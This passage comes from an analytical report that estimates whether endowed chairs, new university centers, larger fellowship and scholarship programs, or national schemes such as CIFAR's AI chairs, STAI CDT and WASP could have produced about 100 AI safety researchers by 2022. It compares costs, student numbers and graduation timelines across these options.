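A student may have helped bring about this grant. In *MILA gets a grant for AI safety research*, an online discussion from 2017, one commenter recalled that Bengio had been dismissive of the risks three years earlier and credited an FLI conference with changing his mind. Another said that David Krueger, then one of Bengio's graduate students, ran safety meetups at Mila and had done a lot to interest Bengio in the subject. These are only recollections, but they suggest that students could draw professors into safety, as well as the reverse.

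Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute was an earlier university employer. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, writes that it hired Stuart Armstrong as a technical AI safety researcher in 2011 and Daniel Dewey, who later joined Open Philanthropy, in 2012. It began funding doctoral students much later. The University of Oxford's *Future of Humanity Institute Scholarship Programme* offered up to eight full doctoral scholarships starting in the 2019–2020 academic year. Applicants could come from philosophy, economics or public policy as well as computer science, so only some of the scholars would have been technical safety researchers. In February 2020, Open Philanthropy gave the institute another $939,263 for doctoral positions. A student who began in autumn 2019 and took three or four years would have finished in late 2022 or 2023.

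The institute also employed early-career researchers through its Research Scholars Programme, and a few later moved into technical AI research. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Next steps for departing research scholars* reports that Chris van Merwijk joined the institute's AI safety team and that Ondrej Bajgar had a place on an Oxford doctoral program in autonomous systems. Others left to study economics or run organisations.

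### When did professors start safety groups?

McAleese gave a founding year for most of the groups on his 2022 list so that he could model the field's growth. He called his dates for three of the professors rough guesses, and two of these are clearly too early.

| Professor | University | McAleese's date | Likely start | Researchers in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell (CHAI) | Berkeley | 2016 | 2016 | 25 |
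| Jacob Steinhardt | Berkeley | 2016 | 2019 | 8 |
| David Krueger | Cambridge | 2016 | 2021 | 7 |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | MIT | None | 2021 | 5 |
| Sam Bowman | New York University | 2020 | 2021 or 2022 | 8 |
| Vincent Conitzer | Carnegie Mellon | None | 2022 | 3 |

Steinhardt was a PhD student at Stanford in 2016 and became a professor at Berkeley in 2019. That December, he received a three-year grant of $1,111,000 to fund students, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)*. Krueger was a student in Montreal until he started his post at Cambridge in 2021.

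Bowman's start in alignment is harder to date because he was already a professor. He joined New York University in 2016 to work on language processing and turned towards alignment several years later. Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Language Model Alignment Research* records a $40,000 grant in June 2022 for his alignment work, and McAleese's 2025 list gives 2022 as the year his alignment group started.

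Most of these groups did open in about 2020 or later. Four of the six started in 2021 or 2022, and Steinhardt's started only shortly before. Of the eight university groups that McAleese added in 2025, six are dated 2020 or later. Both lists may slightly exaggerate the share of groups that are recent, since they would leave out any group that had closed or changed subject by 2022. The newer groups were also much smaller than CHAI, which still had 25 of the 56 researchers in the table.

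A few students had found supervisors before any of these groups existed. Jan Leike and Tom Everitt, for example, wrote doctoral theses on AI safety at the Australian National University under Marcus Hutter, whose own research was mainly on the mathematical theory of intelligence.

The five newer groups could add students to the 2022 total but hardly any graduates. Even a student who joined Steinhardt in autumn 2019 would have been in the fourth year of their doctorate at the end of 2022. Hendrycks was an exception because he had started at Berkeley in 2018, and Steinhardt became one of his supervisors partway through his doctorate.

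Four of the five professors who led the newer groups had some connection with the early programs. Hadfield-Menell trained at CHAI, Steinhardt studied in Liang's FLI-funded group, and Conitzer had an FLI grant in 2015. Krueger had a weaker link, having attended the FLI-funded colloquium series in 2016 and spent some time at CHAI. The fifth, Bowman, seems to have come to the subject without the early programs.

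## Could endowed chairs or more university labs have trained a sizeable cohort by 2022?

A funder with more money in 2016 could have tried to start university safety groups earlier by endowing professorships or founding more centers like CHAI. On fairly favorable assumptions, ten endowed chairs would have added about 30 safety researchers by the end of 2022, and five more centers would have added fewer than 40. Nearly all of them would still have been students, and both totals are far short of 100.

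### The price of a chair

A chair that brings in a new professor realistically costs $5 million. Under UNC-Chapel Hill's current *Standard on Endowment Types Gift Minimums*, the $5 million endowed professorship is the only one that can create and fully fund a new senior post. A $2 million gift can provide a named title and some income for a full professor whom the university already employs.

Some universities charge less. Ohio State University's *Endowment Opportunities* gives a minimum of $3.5 million for a chair as of July 2018. Linfield University, a small university in Oregon, will add a post for as little as $2 million, according to its *Policy on Named, Endowed Distinguished Faculty Positions and Honorifics*. The University of California, San Francisco, a health sciences campus, asks $1 million for a basic endowed professorship and $4 million for a distinguished one in medicine. A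 leading computer science department would probably have been at the expensive end of this range, because it has to compete with companies for staff.

A $5 million chair yields $225,000 a year at a payout of 4.5%, or $250,000 at the 5% rate in Augustana University's *Endowed Chair, Professorship or Department*. If UNC-Chapel Hill is right that a new senior post needs a $5 million gift, the professor's salary and benefits use up most of the payout, and the students need another source of money.

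If the university instead paid the salary and let the professor spend the whole $225,000 on students, the money would support three or four. This assumes each student costs about $63,000 a year, roughly what CHAI's students cost Open Philanthropy in 2020. Endowing a place for one student at that cost would take $1.4 million. North Carolina's $500,000 minimum for a graduate fellowship would yield $22,500 a year, about a third of that cost.

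### Ten chairs, year by year

Suppose a donor endows ten chairs in 2016 for a total of $50 million, more than seven times what AI Impacts estimates the whole field spent that year. The universities advertise that autumn and make offers in spring 2017, and the new professors arrive in autumn 2017. They choose students from the next round of applicants, who start in autumn 2018. If each professor takes two students a year, 20 start every autumn, and 100 have started by autumn 2022.

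Almost none of the 100 would have graduated. The first 20 would be starting their fifth year, and at the US median of 5.8 years they would finish in the summer of 2024. One or two might have finished in four years, as Dan Hendrycks did at Berkeley.

Many of the 100 would also choose topics other than safety. The best available guide to the share who would work on safety is CHAI's record. At the end of 2022, a third of its first nine graduates and about 60% of its current PhD students worked mainly on safety in the narrow sense. The table uses both figures, and an optimistic 80%, to show how the result changes with the year of the gift and the number of students per professor.

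| Year of gift | New students per chair each year | Enrolled in autumn 2022 | Safety researchers at 33% | At 60% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2 | 120 | 40 | 72 | 96 |
| 2016 | 1 | 50 | 17 | 30 | 40 |
| 2016 | 2 | 100 | 33 | 60 | 80 |
| 2016 | 3 | 150 | 50 | 90 | 120 |
| 2018 | 2 | 60 | 20 | 36 | 48 |

These figures hold only if all ten searches succeed at the first attempt and no student drops out or graduates early. Even then, only one of the 15 combinations reaches 100 safety researchers. That combination requires each professor to take three students a year and supervise 15 at once by 2022. Jacob Steinhardt's group at Berkeley, which began in 2019, had about eight researchers by 2022.

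The table still includes people who would have worked on safety without the chairs. If half the researchers would have done so, the same guess as for CHAI, the chairs would have added 30 of the 60 in the central case. The professors could add up to ten more, but only if the chairs had drawn them into safety from another subject. At three or four additional researchers per chair, a donor would need 25 to 33 chairs to add 100 researchers, which would cost $125 million to $167 million before paying for any students.

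Supporting the students would cost much less than the $50 million endowment. The ten groups would need about 233 student-years of support between autumn 2018 and the end of 2022, which comes to $14.7 million at $63,000 a year. The chairs would pay out about $12 million over the professors' first five years and four months. The program would therefore have spent around $27 million by the end of 2022, or $900,000 per additional researcher, and the $50 million would still be invested.

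An endowment is a poor choice for a funder with a deadline because it provides most of its funding after that date. The same donor could have supported almost twice as many groups by promising salaries and student funding for a fixed number of years. However, a department might not create a permanent post in return for temporary funding.

### A chair for a professor already in place

Giving the chair to a professor already at the university avoids the search. The professor could take on a new student by autumn 2017, or move an enrolled student to safety research within months. This kind of chair would also cost less, since North Carolina's price for one is $2 million.

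The gift may add very little capacity, however. At 4.5% it yields $90,000 a year, enough for one student and part of another. Ten such chairs would cost $20 million and pay for about 14 students at a time. If the professor used the income to replace another grant, the university might not train anyone extra. The chair doesn't necessarily free up the professor's time either. Under the University of Oregon's *Named and Endowed Faculty Positions*, holders of endowed positions get no reduction in teaching.

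An ordinary grant buys more research before a deadline than an endowed chair does. Percy Liang's 2017 grant from Open Philanthropy cost about $334,000 a year and was meant to support around three students. Six years at that rate would cost $2 million, the same as a North Carolina chair for a sitting professor. Ten such grants would have supported 30 students instead of 14, and would have started immediately. At CHAI's rates, though, those 30 students would include only nine additional safety researchers.

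### Three or five more centers

A center brings together several professors who already have posts, so it can start faster than a new chair. The table shows what more centers would have added if they had opened in 2016 and matched CHAI. By the end of 2022, CHAI had about 15 safety researchers, roughly half of them additional, for $10.5 million in direct grants.

| New centers | Direct grants to the end of 2022 | Safety researchers | Additional | Additional, if half as productive as CHAI |
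|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $31.5 million | 45 | 22 or 23 | 11 |
| 5 | $52.5 million | 75 | 37 or 38 | 19 |
| 14 | $147 million | 210 | 105 | 52 or 53 |

The last column is included because CHAI had unusual advantages, such as outside money and students already working on the subject. Most new centers would have had to recruit interested students from scratch. But a center at a university with no safety research might have reached students who had no other way into the subject, so a larger share of its researchers would have been additions to the field.

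Larger centers are the more promising variation. Russell had thought CHAI could use $7 million a year, which would support 58 PhD students at $120,000 each, the rate implied by the 2021 renewal. Five centers of that size would have 290 students and cost about $35 million a year. At CHAI's rates, 87 of those students would be additional safety researchers, which is close to 100.

CHAI's number of PhD students did not rise after the 2021 renewal, so its record gives little reason to expect growth on that scale. Supervision would also have been a problem. At CHAI's ratio of about three PhD students per faculty investigator, the five large centers would have needed around 100 professors.

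### Who could have led them?

Very few senior academics wanted to make AI safety their main subject in 2016. Russell was the clearest exception, and money mattered in his case, since Open Philanthropy understood that he would not announce a center without substantial new funding. But he was the only leader who was ready to start one and waiting for a donor.

A second center could have gone to Montreal, where Yoshua Bengio accepted money for safety research in 2017. A third might have been possible at Stanford under Liang, who was still early in his career, or at Cornell, where two professors were already CHAI partners. The other candidates are much less convincing. Liang, Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan had each committed only about a fifth of their research time, so five such professors would spend as much time on safety as one who worked on it full-time.

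Filling ten chairs would have been harder still, because each professor had to be free to move as well as interested. Steinhardt, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and David Krueger were still PhD students in early 2017, so a committee that had to make a senior appointment that spring would probably have hired someone from a neighboring subject such as robust machine learning. That professor might then have continued much the same research as before. If the ten professors' students had divided their efforts as FLI's first grantees did, about 26 of the 100 would have worked on safety in the narrow sense, and perhaps 13 would have been additional.

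Companies were competing for the same professors. Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup shared in Open Philanthropy's 2017 Montreal grant, and within months both had taken jobs running new industry labs in the city, Pineau for Facebook and Precup for DeepMind. Pieter Abbeel, one of CHAI's founding professors, co-founded a robotics company the same year. All three kept their university posts and continued to supervise students, but a professor with a second job has less time to take up a new subject.

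A complete departure would do more damage. If a chairholder left in summer 2019 and the university replaced them by autumn 2020, the new professor's first students would arrive in autumn 2021, so the chair would miss two of its five classes of students before the deadline. Its existing students would also have to find another supervisor, possibly one with no interest in safety.

### How far can a donor control the appointment?

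A donor has little say over who gets the chair. At the University of Oregon, a committee normally reviews the candidates and advises the dean, and the provost must approve the appointment.

Rules on academic rank would have mattered because AI safety was a young field, and the people most committed to it were mostly too junior for a permanent chair. At UNC-Chapel Hill, for example, a full professor can hold a $2 million chair for the rest of their full-time service, but an assistant or associate professor can hold it only for a limited, renewable period and under a lesser title.

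The donor has even less influence after the appointment. Tenure exists partly to let professors change their minds about what is worth studying, and a subject like "safe and beneficial AI" is broad enough to cover most research on reliability. A funder can decline to renew a temporary grant, as Open Philanthropy was prepared to do with Bengio's, but an endowment never comes up for renewal.

### Three programs that built university fields

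The estimates so far are based on CHAI and a handful of professors. Larger programs in other fields show how quickly universities can respond when funding is available.

| Program | Period | Money | Professors | Students and trainees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada CIFAR AI Chairs | 2017–2021 | C$86.5 million | 105 chairs | 1,431 at the AI institutes in 2020–21, up from 504 in 2017–18 |
| Whitaker Foundation, biomedical engineering | 1976–2006 | Over $710 million | Nearly 1,500 given research grants | Over 400 graduate fellows |
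| Hartford Foundation, academic geriatrics centers | 1988–2005 | Over $36 million | Over 100 supported each year by 2005 | Hundreds of scholars, including junior faculty |

The Canadian program is the closest comparison, since it dealt with AI and began in 2017. The federal government paid for it through CIFAR, a research organisation in Toronto. Three institutes, in Edmonton, Montreal and Toronto, nominated professors for five-year chairs, and CIFAR approved the nominations. The program had 43 chairs in 2018–19, 80 a year later and 105 by March 2021, according to the industry department's evaluation, ISED (2022).

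This is much faster than the ten-chair model allows, because fifty of the 105 chairs went to professors Canada wanted to keep, who did not have to move, and because the program was open to AI researchers in general, of whom there were many. A program limited to safety could not have filled 105 chairs by 2021.

The funding averaged about C$824,000 per chair, which professors could spend on students, equipment, research costs or their own pay. At one institute, 42% went to graduate students and 40% to salary supplements, which suggests that AI professors were expensive to keep. Of the 52 chairholders who answered ISED's survey, 39 had considered a post abroad. The interviewees also valued being able to hold a joint position with a company, and Canada let professors work part-time in industry to keep them from leaving universities entirely.

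The number of students and postdocs at the institutes nearly tripled in three years, but the chairs account for only part of the increase. The count includes everyone supervised by any institute member, and the institutes were adding members. Students also had other reasons to study AI at the time.

Judging by later Canadian figures, two new PhD students a year is a generous assumption for an AI professor. ISED's *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* (2025) gives 254 graduates supervised by 121 chairs in 2022–23 and 310 supervised by 129 chairs in 2023–24, or 2.1 to 2.4 per chair. CIFAR (2023) includes master's students and postdocs in its count of graduates, so the number of PhDs must be smaller.

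In the ISED survey, 42% of chairholders said that their work would not have happened without the funding, and 65% said that CIFAR's networks and programs had influenced the direction of their research. Grant recipients have an obvious reason to say this, but their answers still suggest that five-year funding can move established professors towards new subjects. The evaluation mentions AI safety as a subject they could turn to quickly, but does not give the number who did.

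The institutes could have trained 100 safety researchers by redirecting just 7% of their 1,431 students and postdocs in 2020–21, or 11% of the increase since 2017–18. Persuading the managers of a large public program to favor safety might therefore have produced more safety researchers than ten private chairs. But the government would have had to agree, and its main aims were to attract talent and help the economy.

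Canada's program had 143 chairs by May 2026, when CIFAR committed the last C$24 million of its current funding to 42 professors (The Logic, 2026). The country's new AI strategy expands the program, according to University Affairs' *New federal AI strategy emphasizes university research, training and commercialization*. Even so, in one ranking cited by ISED, Canada's share of the very best AI researchers fell from 10% in 2019 to 3% in 2022 because other countries were growing faster.

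The Whitaker Foundation's funding of biomedical engineering is the best evidence that a private donor can build a university field. The United States had 22 biomedical engineering departments in the early 1990s and later had 80, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Biomedical Engineering Willed into Existence*. The Roundtable is an association of donors and tends to celebrate their successes, but growth on this scale is hard to explain without Whitaker's money.

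The Whitaker Foundation gave most of its individual support to professors at the start of their careers. Its $710 million works out to about $473,000 for each of the roughly 1,500 who received research grants, although the total also paid for new departments, buildings and student fellowships. These professors had usually trained in an established branch of engineering, so the foundation could draw on a large supply of qualified people. The AI safety field could have done the same only by recruiting from the rest of machine learning.

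Some universities moved quickly once they had the money. In November 1997, Whitaker gave the University of Wisconsin–Madison $1 million for two new professors, graduate fellowships, a teaching laboratory and small research grants. The university expected its first doctoral students the following autumn, according to UW–Madison's *Biomedical Engineering Program Receives $1 Million Boost* (1997). It already had teachers and courses from its master's program. Boston University's newspaper, *B.U. Bridge* (2003), reported that another Whitaker award funded 12 new full-time professors there.

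Wisconsin's schedule is about a year faster than the one assumed for the ten chairs. At Wisconsin's pace, a gift made in autumn 2016 would have brought the first students in autumn 2017 and a total of 120 by autumn 2022, the same as in the table's row for 2015. But the students would have taken just as long to finish, and at the median time for a computer science doctorate, the first class would have graduated in the summer of 2023.

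The John A. Hartford Foundation used centers to build up geriatrics, the study of medicine for older people. It began by giving $6.4 million to ten medical schools between 1988 and 1992 to recruit and train faculty and fellows, according to the foundation's *Celebrating Thirty Years of Aging and Health*. All ten already had expertise in geriatrics. There were 13 centers in 1991, and the last of the 28 opened in 2008.

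The centers were cheap because universities and other funders paid most of the costs. In 2005 the John A. Hartford Foundation spent $2.6 million on a network that supported over 100 medical faculty, or at most $26,000 each. According to its *2005 Annual Report*, the federal government funded research fellowships in geriatrics for only one year, after which many promising doctors left for clinical practice. A small amount of money at that point could keep a doctor in research after others had already paid for years of training.

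By the John A. Hartford Foundation's own count, its centers trained 68% of all US geriatrics fellows. A later history in a medical journal, *John A. Hartford Foundation Centers of Excellence Program*, cites two evaluations that found that geriatrics faculty had grown in number and were winning promotions, research grants and leadership positions. The foundation also put $39 million into the Beeson awards for individual researchers on aging, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Putting Geriatric Medicine on the Map*. With help from other donors, the awards supported ten researchers a year, each receiving $150,000 annually for three years.

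Hartford kept more control than the donor of a chair usually has. Its staff reviewed each grant after the first year, and an outside evaluator visited a year or two later, before the staff reviewed it again. Trustees sometimes joined the visits, partly because deans and university presidents were more likely to attend if trustees were there. Norman Volk, a former chair of the foundation's board, described this system in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Norman Volk, April 1, 2016* (2016). When a grant ran into trouble, he said, the cause was often a problem at the institution, such as a dean leaving without a successor. About 90% of the troubled grants later improved.

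Open Philanthropy had heard about the limits of this approach a month before Holden Karnofsky made AI a priority. Volk told its staff that progress inside medical schools had been slow because medical education changes slowly. He estimated that the country needed about 20,000 geriatric specialists and had fewer than 7,000, more than 30 years after Hartford chose the field. Geriatrics requires an extra year of training and pays less than many other specialties. A new PhD in machine learning who stayed at a university to work on safety made a similar sacrifice by giving up a technology company salary.

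## Could larger fellowship programs have trained a sizeable cohort by 2022?

Forty fellowships a year from 2016 to 2020 would have cost about $47 million. If they had worked as well as the Open Phil AI Fellowship did, they would have added roughly 8 to 15 safety researchers by the end of 2022. A program for students already committed to AI safety could have done better, but there were too few such students to fill it.

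Fellowships can produce graduates sooner than endowed chairs because they can fund students who already have a place, a supervisor and some training, without a professor having to be hired first. A funder can advertise in the autumn and choose fellows in the spring. A student who has completed three years of a US doctorate has a median of about 2.8 years left. If that student's fellowship began in autumn 2019, they would typically graduate in summer 2022, two years before the first students of a chair endowed in 2016 would.

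The shortage of supervisors is also less of a problem for fellowships than for chairs, because an enrolled student can try to persuade their own professor to supervise the work or find a second supervisor elsewhere.

### Two hundred fellows

Open Philanthropy spent an average of about $235,000 per fellow in the classes of 2018 to 2021, so 200 fellows would have cost about $47 million. It had chosen only 25 by 2020, an eighth as many. About 15 of those 25 had finished or left university by the end of 2022, and at the same rate, most of the 200 would have too.

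The rest of the calculation depends on the share of fellows who worked mainly on AI safety, in the narrow sense, at the end of 2022, and on the share of those researchers who would have done something else without the award.

| Record used for the first share | Share in safety | Out of 200 | Additional, if one in four | Additional, if half | Additional, if all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Phil fellows, 2018–2020 | 8% | 16 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
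| Open Phil fellows, all five classes | 29% | 59 | 15 | 29 | 59 |
| CHAI's PhD students in 2022 | 60% | 120 | 30 | 60 | 120 |
| Open Phil fellows, 2022 only | 73% | 145 | 36 | 73 | 145 |

The estimates of 8 and 15 come from the first two rows. They use the same guesses about the real fellowship as before, that the award was decisive for one of the two safety researchers in the first three classes and for one in four across all five classes. At those rates, each additional researcher would have cost between $3 million and $6 million.

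The larger program would have added 100 researchers only if half of its fellows had gone into safety because of the award. In the real program, about one in 25 did in the first three classes, and three in 41 did overall. At one in 25, adding 100 researchers would have required 2,500 fellows and almost $590 million.

The choice of fellows affects both shares, so a funder can't pick the best figure for each. Students who already work on safety are likely to stay in it, which is why that share is so high for the 2022 class, but they are also the most likely to have worked on it anyway. The 145 in the bottom right corner would require 200 students who cared enough about safety to stay in the field but would all have worked on something else without the money.

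Changing the program's dates makes less difference. It is already optimistic to assume a first class in spring 2016, since the funder would have had to advertise before Open Philanthropy made AI a priority. Starting in 2018 would have left 120 fellows and cut every number in the table by 40%. Continuing until 2022 would have raised the total to 280 fellows and the cost to $66 million, and the newest fellows could have counted as active researchers while still students.

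If 73% of 280 fellows had worked on safety, and half of those would not have done so without the fellowship, the program would have added 102 researchers. That meets the yardstick in theory, but it requires 204 fellows working on safety, including 102 who would have done so anyway. Universities probably had between 111 and 131 safety researchers of every kind in 2022, including professors and postdocs. The program would have had to fund nearly every safety PhD student in the world and find about as many others who would join the field only with a fellowship.

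### Were there enough good applicants?

There were enough able students to fill forty fellowships a year, which is less than 3% of the number of computer science doctorates that US universities awarded in 2022. But Open Philanthropy had just over 180 applicants in 2018, so making forty awards would have meant accepting 22% of them instead of about 4%.

The number of applicants did not depend much on the number of places, since the smallest class, in 2021, drew the most applications. A program with 40 places might have attracted more applicants, especially if it advertised well, but it could not have counted on getting five times as many. Even with about 380 applicants, as in 2020, it would have accepted about 11%.

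A simple model gives some idea of the loss in quality. Suppose that applicants' ability follows a bell curve and that reviewers can rank everyone perfectly. If 4% of applicants were accepted, the average fellow would be as able as an applicant at the 98th percentile. If 22% were accepted, that would fall to about the 91st percentile.

Real reviewers make mistakes, which narrows the gap. If their scores had a correlation of 0.5 with how good a researcher each applicant became, the average fellow would fall from about the 86th percentile of applicants to the 75th. The 0.5 is a guess, but the less accurate the selection, the less average quality falls as a program grows. Most of the additional fellows would probably have been competent researchers. The drop in quality would matter more if a handful of exceptional people account for most of a field's progress, because the best applicants would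 already have won places in the smaller program.

A shortage of interest in safety would have been a bigger problem. Open Philanthropy has not published how many applicants cared about preventing catastrophe, but the fellows' profiles allow a rough estimate. Four of the 25 fellows from 2018 to 2020, or 16%, had research plans mainly about alignment or the safety of advanced AI. If the same share of applications came from people with such plans, that would be about 118 of the roughly 735 submitted in those three years, counting repeat applicants each time they applied.

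That is probably an overestimate, because Open Philanthropy favoured students interested in AI's long-term effects, so the winners were likely more focused on safety than the applicants. Forty awards a year over the same three years would have totalled 120. To give them all to committed students, the funder would have had to accept nearly every committed applicant, regardless of ability.

The supply was smaller still in 2016 and 2017. In McAleese's first model, the whole field had fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, including students. The first classes of a large program would therefore have been mostly people the funder hoped to interest in safety later, and the real fellowship had little success with such people. Of the 25 fellows who had shown no sign of safety work when they received the award, none was working on safety in the narrow sense by the end of 2022.

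### Scholarships for committed students

Open Philanthropy briefly tried the opposite approach in 2018 with two scholarships for committed safety students, meant to cover tuition, fees, living expenses and travel. The scholarships cost about $159,000 in total over two years, or roughly $40,000 per student per year. Both recipients were doctoral students working on safety at the end of 2022, Michael Cohen at Oxford and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov at Cambridge.

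Two people are too few to estimate a retention rate, and an unusually committed student might have found another way to continue. Still, the scholarships seem a better model than the fellowship for a funder who wants more safety researchers by a fixed date. Two hundred scholarships would have cost about $16 million, a third of the cost of the larger program, if the funder could have found enough suitable students.

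An anonymous advocate of such awards publicly argued that funders should offer them to safety-minded PhD students more generally. Funders already supported several small groups of early-career people, including the Open Phil fellows, a couple of master's students, junior researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and independent researchers with grants from Paul Christiano. The advocate reasoned that the worldwide pool of safety-oriented PhD students included these groups, so it was stronger in total and not much weaker on average. Students with their own funding could also negotiate for the best supervisor and the most freedom. The advocate named Marcus Hutter in Australia and Roger Grosse and David Duvenaud in Toronto as professors with at least some interest in safety.

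The advocate acknowledged that students who had failed to get funding elsewhere might be weaker, and suggested that a funder could require admission to one of the top ten universities. The advocate also argued that reading 100 applications a year would be little work compared with the research that three more PhD students could do over five years.

Some funders preferred to pay supervisors and let them choose the students. According to Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)*, Open Philanthropy did this in December 2019 with a grant to Jacob Steinhardt for students working on topics such as robustness, learning human values and combining different people's preferences. The advocate replied that a keen student is one of the best ways to draw a professor into an unfamiliar subject. David Krueger's apparent influence on Yoshua Bengio in Montreal supports this.

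Catherine Olsson, who investigated the 2020 class of fellows for Open Philanthropy with Daniel Dewey, disputed the comparison. She pointed out that most of the fellows were not early-career safety researchers. She also thought it would take much more evidence to show that the wider pool was nearly as strong as a select group within it. Arithmetic supports her second point. If ten students score 90 out of 100 and another 90 score 60, the average of all 100 is only 63.

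The advocate then made a narrower claim that left out the fellows, saying that safety students at universities ranked roughly 10th to 30th were comparable to the Oxford scholars and Christiano's grantees. This is plausible, but neither side offered data. Olsson's objection matters more for a program of 40 a year than for a small one, because the larger program would have had to recruit heavily from the wider pool.

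Another participant doubted that scholarships would buy students much freedom. Good PhD candidates in the United States rarely go without funding, and even those with their own money usually get more support if they work on something that excites their supervisor. At least one Open Phil fellow, Lydia T. Liu, had also received a Microsoft fellowship, according to Open Philanthropy. The same participant thought money might still help by letting students pay for a shorter commute or for someone else to do time-consuming chores.

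Probably the strongest argument against expecting scholarships to enlarge the field is that committed students would have had a stipend and a willing supervisor anyway. A scholarship makes such a student's life easier but doesn't add a researcher to the field. It could make a difference to a student whose only funding offer was tied to a professor's unrelated project, or to someone choosing between a doctorate and a job.

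The advocate suggested a small program of up to three scholarships a year, or at most 21 people if it had run from 2016 to 2022. Even if all 21 had stayed in AI safety, and half would not have done so without the scholarships, the program would have added only 10 or 11 researchers.

### Britain's doctoral center for safe and trusted AI

The British government funded a doctoral program devoted to safe AI, the Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted AI (STAI CDT), at about the time Open Philanthropy was choosing its second class. King's College London and Imperial College London run the program, which planned to admit around 65 students over five years, starting in September 2019, according to *King's to share in £100 million investment in AI* (King's College London, 2019).

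The classes were small at first. STAI CDT lists 11 students in its first class, and its *UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI Welcomes its Second Cohort* (2020) reports another 11. The 2021 class had ten, and Albert Meroño Peñuela, a computer scientist at King's, advertised 12 funded places for 2022. If the center filled them all, it had admitted 44 students by the end of that year. It admitted 20 more in October 2023, according to its *UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI Welcomes its fifth cohort* (2023).

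None of the 44 appears to have graduated by the end of 2022. The earliest of the ten doctorates in STAI CDT's *Theses* dates from 2023. Seven of the ten belong to members of the first class, of whom one finished in 2023, four in 2024 and two in 2025. British PhD students therefore do not always finish within the four years their funding is meant to cover, although the pandemic must have delayed this class. A British program that opened in autumn 2018 could have had few graduates by the end of 2022, even after four years.

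Despite the center's title, much of its work is AI safety only in the broad sense. Students concentrate on symbolic AI, which represents knowledge and reasoning explicitly, for example as logical rules. STAI CDT's *PhD programme* explains that people can check a symbolic model, prove that solutions based on it are correct, and understand the explanations it provides. By 2022, most safety researchers were worried about deep learning systems, which are much harder to check. Some of the center's students did try to connect the two approaches by verifying neural networks or expressing their behaviour as logical rules.

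Three of the 21 students in the 2019 and 2021 classes, Jazon Szabo, Alex Jackson and Matt MacDermott, described alignment as their subject or a main interest. Others studied how to explain a system's decisions, find bias in data, or teach robots to interact safely with people. If the same proportion held among the 44 students, about six would have been working on alignment in 2022.

The completed theses suggest a slightly higher share. Francis Rhys Ward wrote about deception by AI agents, Szabo about moral uncertainty and AI, and Nandi Schoots about untangling neural networks. Counting all three as safety research in the narrow sense, which is generous, would imply 13 of the 44. Schoots arrived with an interest in AI inspired by psychology, which suggests that students can move closer to safety during a doctorate.

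Little is known about where the graduates went. Mackenzie Jorgensen, who is not on the list of theses, told STAI CDT that she had joined the Alan Turing Institute in London to work on human oversight and the governance of AI. Avinash Kori, who is also missing from the list, wrote his thesis on visual reasoning, according to STAI CDT.

The cost of this center is not public, but UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the government's research funder, gives totals for the 16 AI centers it supported in 2018. It contributed £100 million and expected the centers to train around 1,000 students over eight years. Outside partners added £78 million and the universities £23 million. The public cost was therefore about £100,000 per student, and the full cost about £201,000, or roughly $260,000 at $1.30 to the pound. That is close to the cost of an Open Phil fellow, although some of the partners' contributions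 may have been equipment or staff time.

A center of this kind could have started earlier. If one had opened in 2016 and taken 11 students a year, it would have admitted 77 by the end of 2022. Based on the two shares above, between 11 and 23 of them would have worked on safety in the narrow sense, and some of those would have done so without the center. At the higher share, five similar centers might have produced 100 such researchers, but they would have had to recruit from the same small group of interested students.

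### Sweden's WASP

Sweden provides a test on a much larger scale. The Wallenberg AI, Autonomous Systems and Software Program (WASP) is the country's largest research program ever, and its graduate school covers eight universities. The Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation, a private charity, announced it in May 2015 with SEK 1.8 billion to spend by 2025. The program originally aimed to take on 200 PhD students and recruit 16 faculty members.

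WASP found its first students quickly, even in a smaller country than Britain or the United States. It approved its first projects less than six months after the announcement, and 48 students started in the first round, between late autumn 2015 and winter 2016, according to WASP (2025). The program could use existing professors at strong engineering departments, and it accepted people working on anything from robotics to software testing.

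The foundation kept adding money to WASP. In 2017, the program's host, Linköping University, announced a budget of SEK 3 billion and a new target of at least 250 research students, 75 of them based in industry (Linköping University, 2017). The budget reached SEK 5.5 billion two years later (Linköping University, 2019). By June 2022, WASP was aiming for 600 completed PhDs and 80 faculty recruits (WASP, 2022).

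Graduates came much later than the funding. WASP's hundredth PhD thesis, counting all subjects, came in 2023 or 2024, more than seven years after the program's launch. By April 2025 it had admitted over 740 PhD students, of whom more than 180 had graduated. The proportion was low partly because the program had expanded in 2017 and 2019, so many students had joined only recently.

| WASP | Figure |
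|---|---|
| First students | 48, from late 2015 to winter 2016 |
| PhD graduates by the end of 2022 | Fewer than 100 |
| PhD students admitted by April 2025 | More than 740 |
| PhD graduates by April 2025 | More than 180 |
| Planned budget to 2031 | SEK 6.5 billion |

The budget of SEK 6.5 billion is about $650 million at ten kronor to the dollar. The Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation's *WASP* gives the foundation's share as SEK 5.1 billion, with universities and companies providing the rest. Dividing the budget by the target of 600 graduates gives about $1.1 million per graduate. This is far more than a fellowship costs because the budget also pays for professors, postdocs and facilities where researchers and companies can test ideas together.

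WASP soon stopped relying only on existing professors. By April 2025 it had recruited 75 researchers from abroad, ranging from assistant professors to senior full professors. A standard offer covered the recruit's salary for four years, one or two PhD students for four years, and two postdocs for two years each. Funding students and supervisors together avoided the imbalance that Dewey had warned about. A safety fellowship of 40 a year would eventually have needed something similar, and would have cost much more than $47 million.

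WASP's research included safety, but mostly in the broad sense. Its AI researchers worked on making algorithms efficient and safe, particularly in physical systems such as robots, and its software researchers studied how to test autonomous systems. In April 2020, Olov Andersson, one of its best-known graduates, finished a thesis on how robots can make safe decisions under uncertainty. Other graduates became professors, took postdoctoral positions abroad or went into industry. Lars Svensson, from the first class, studied how autonomous cars and trucks can handle critical situations, and now runs a forestry automation company.

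By 2025, three years after the 2022 deadline, WASP employed about 900 researchers, half of them doctoral students. Even with that extra time, the program would have added 100 AI safety researchers only if more than a fifth of those 450 students had entered the field because of it.

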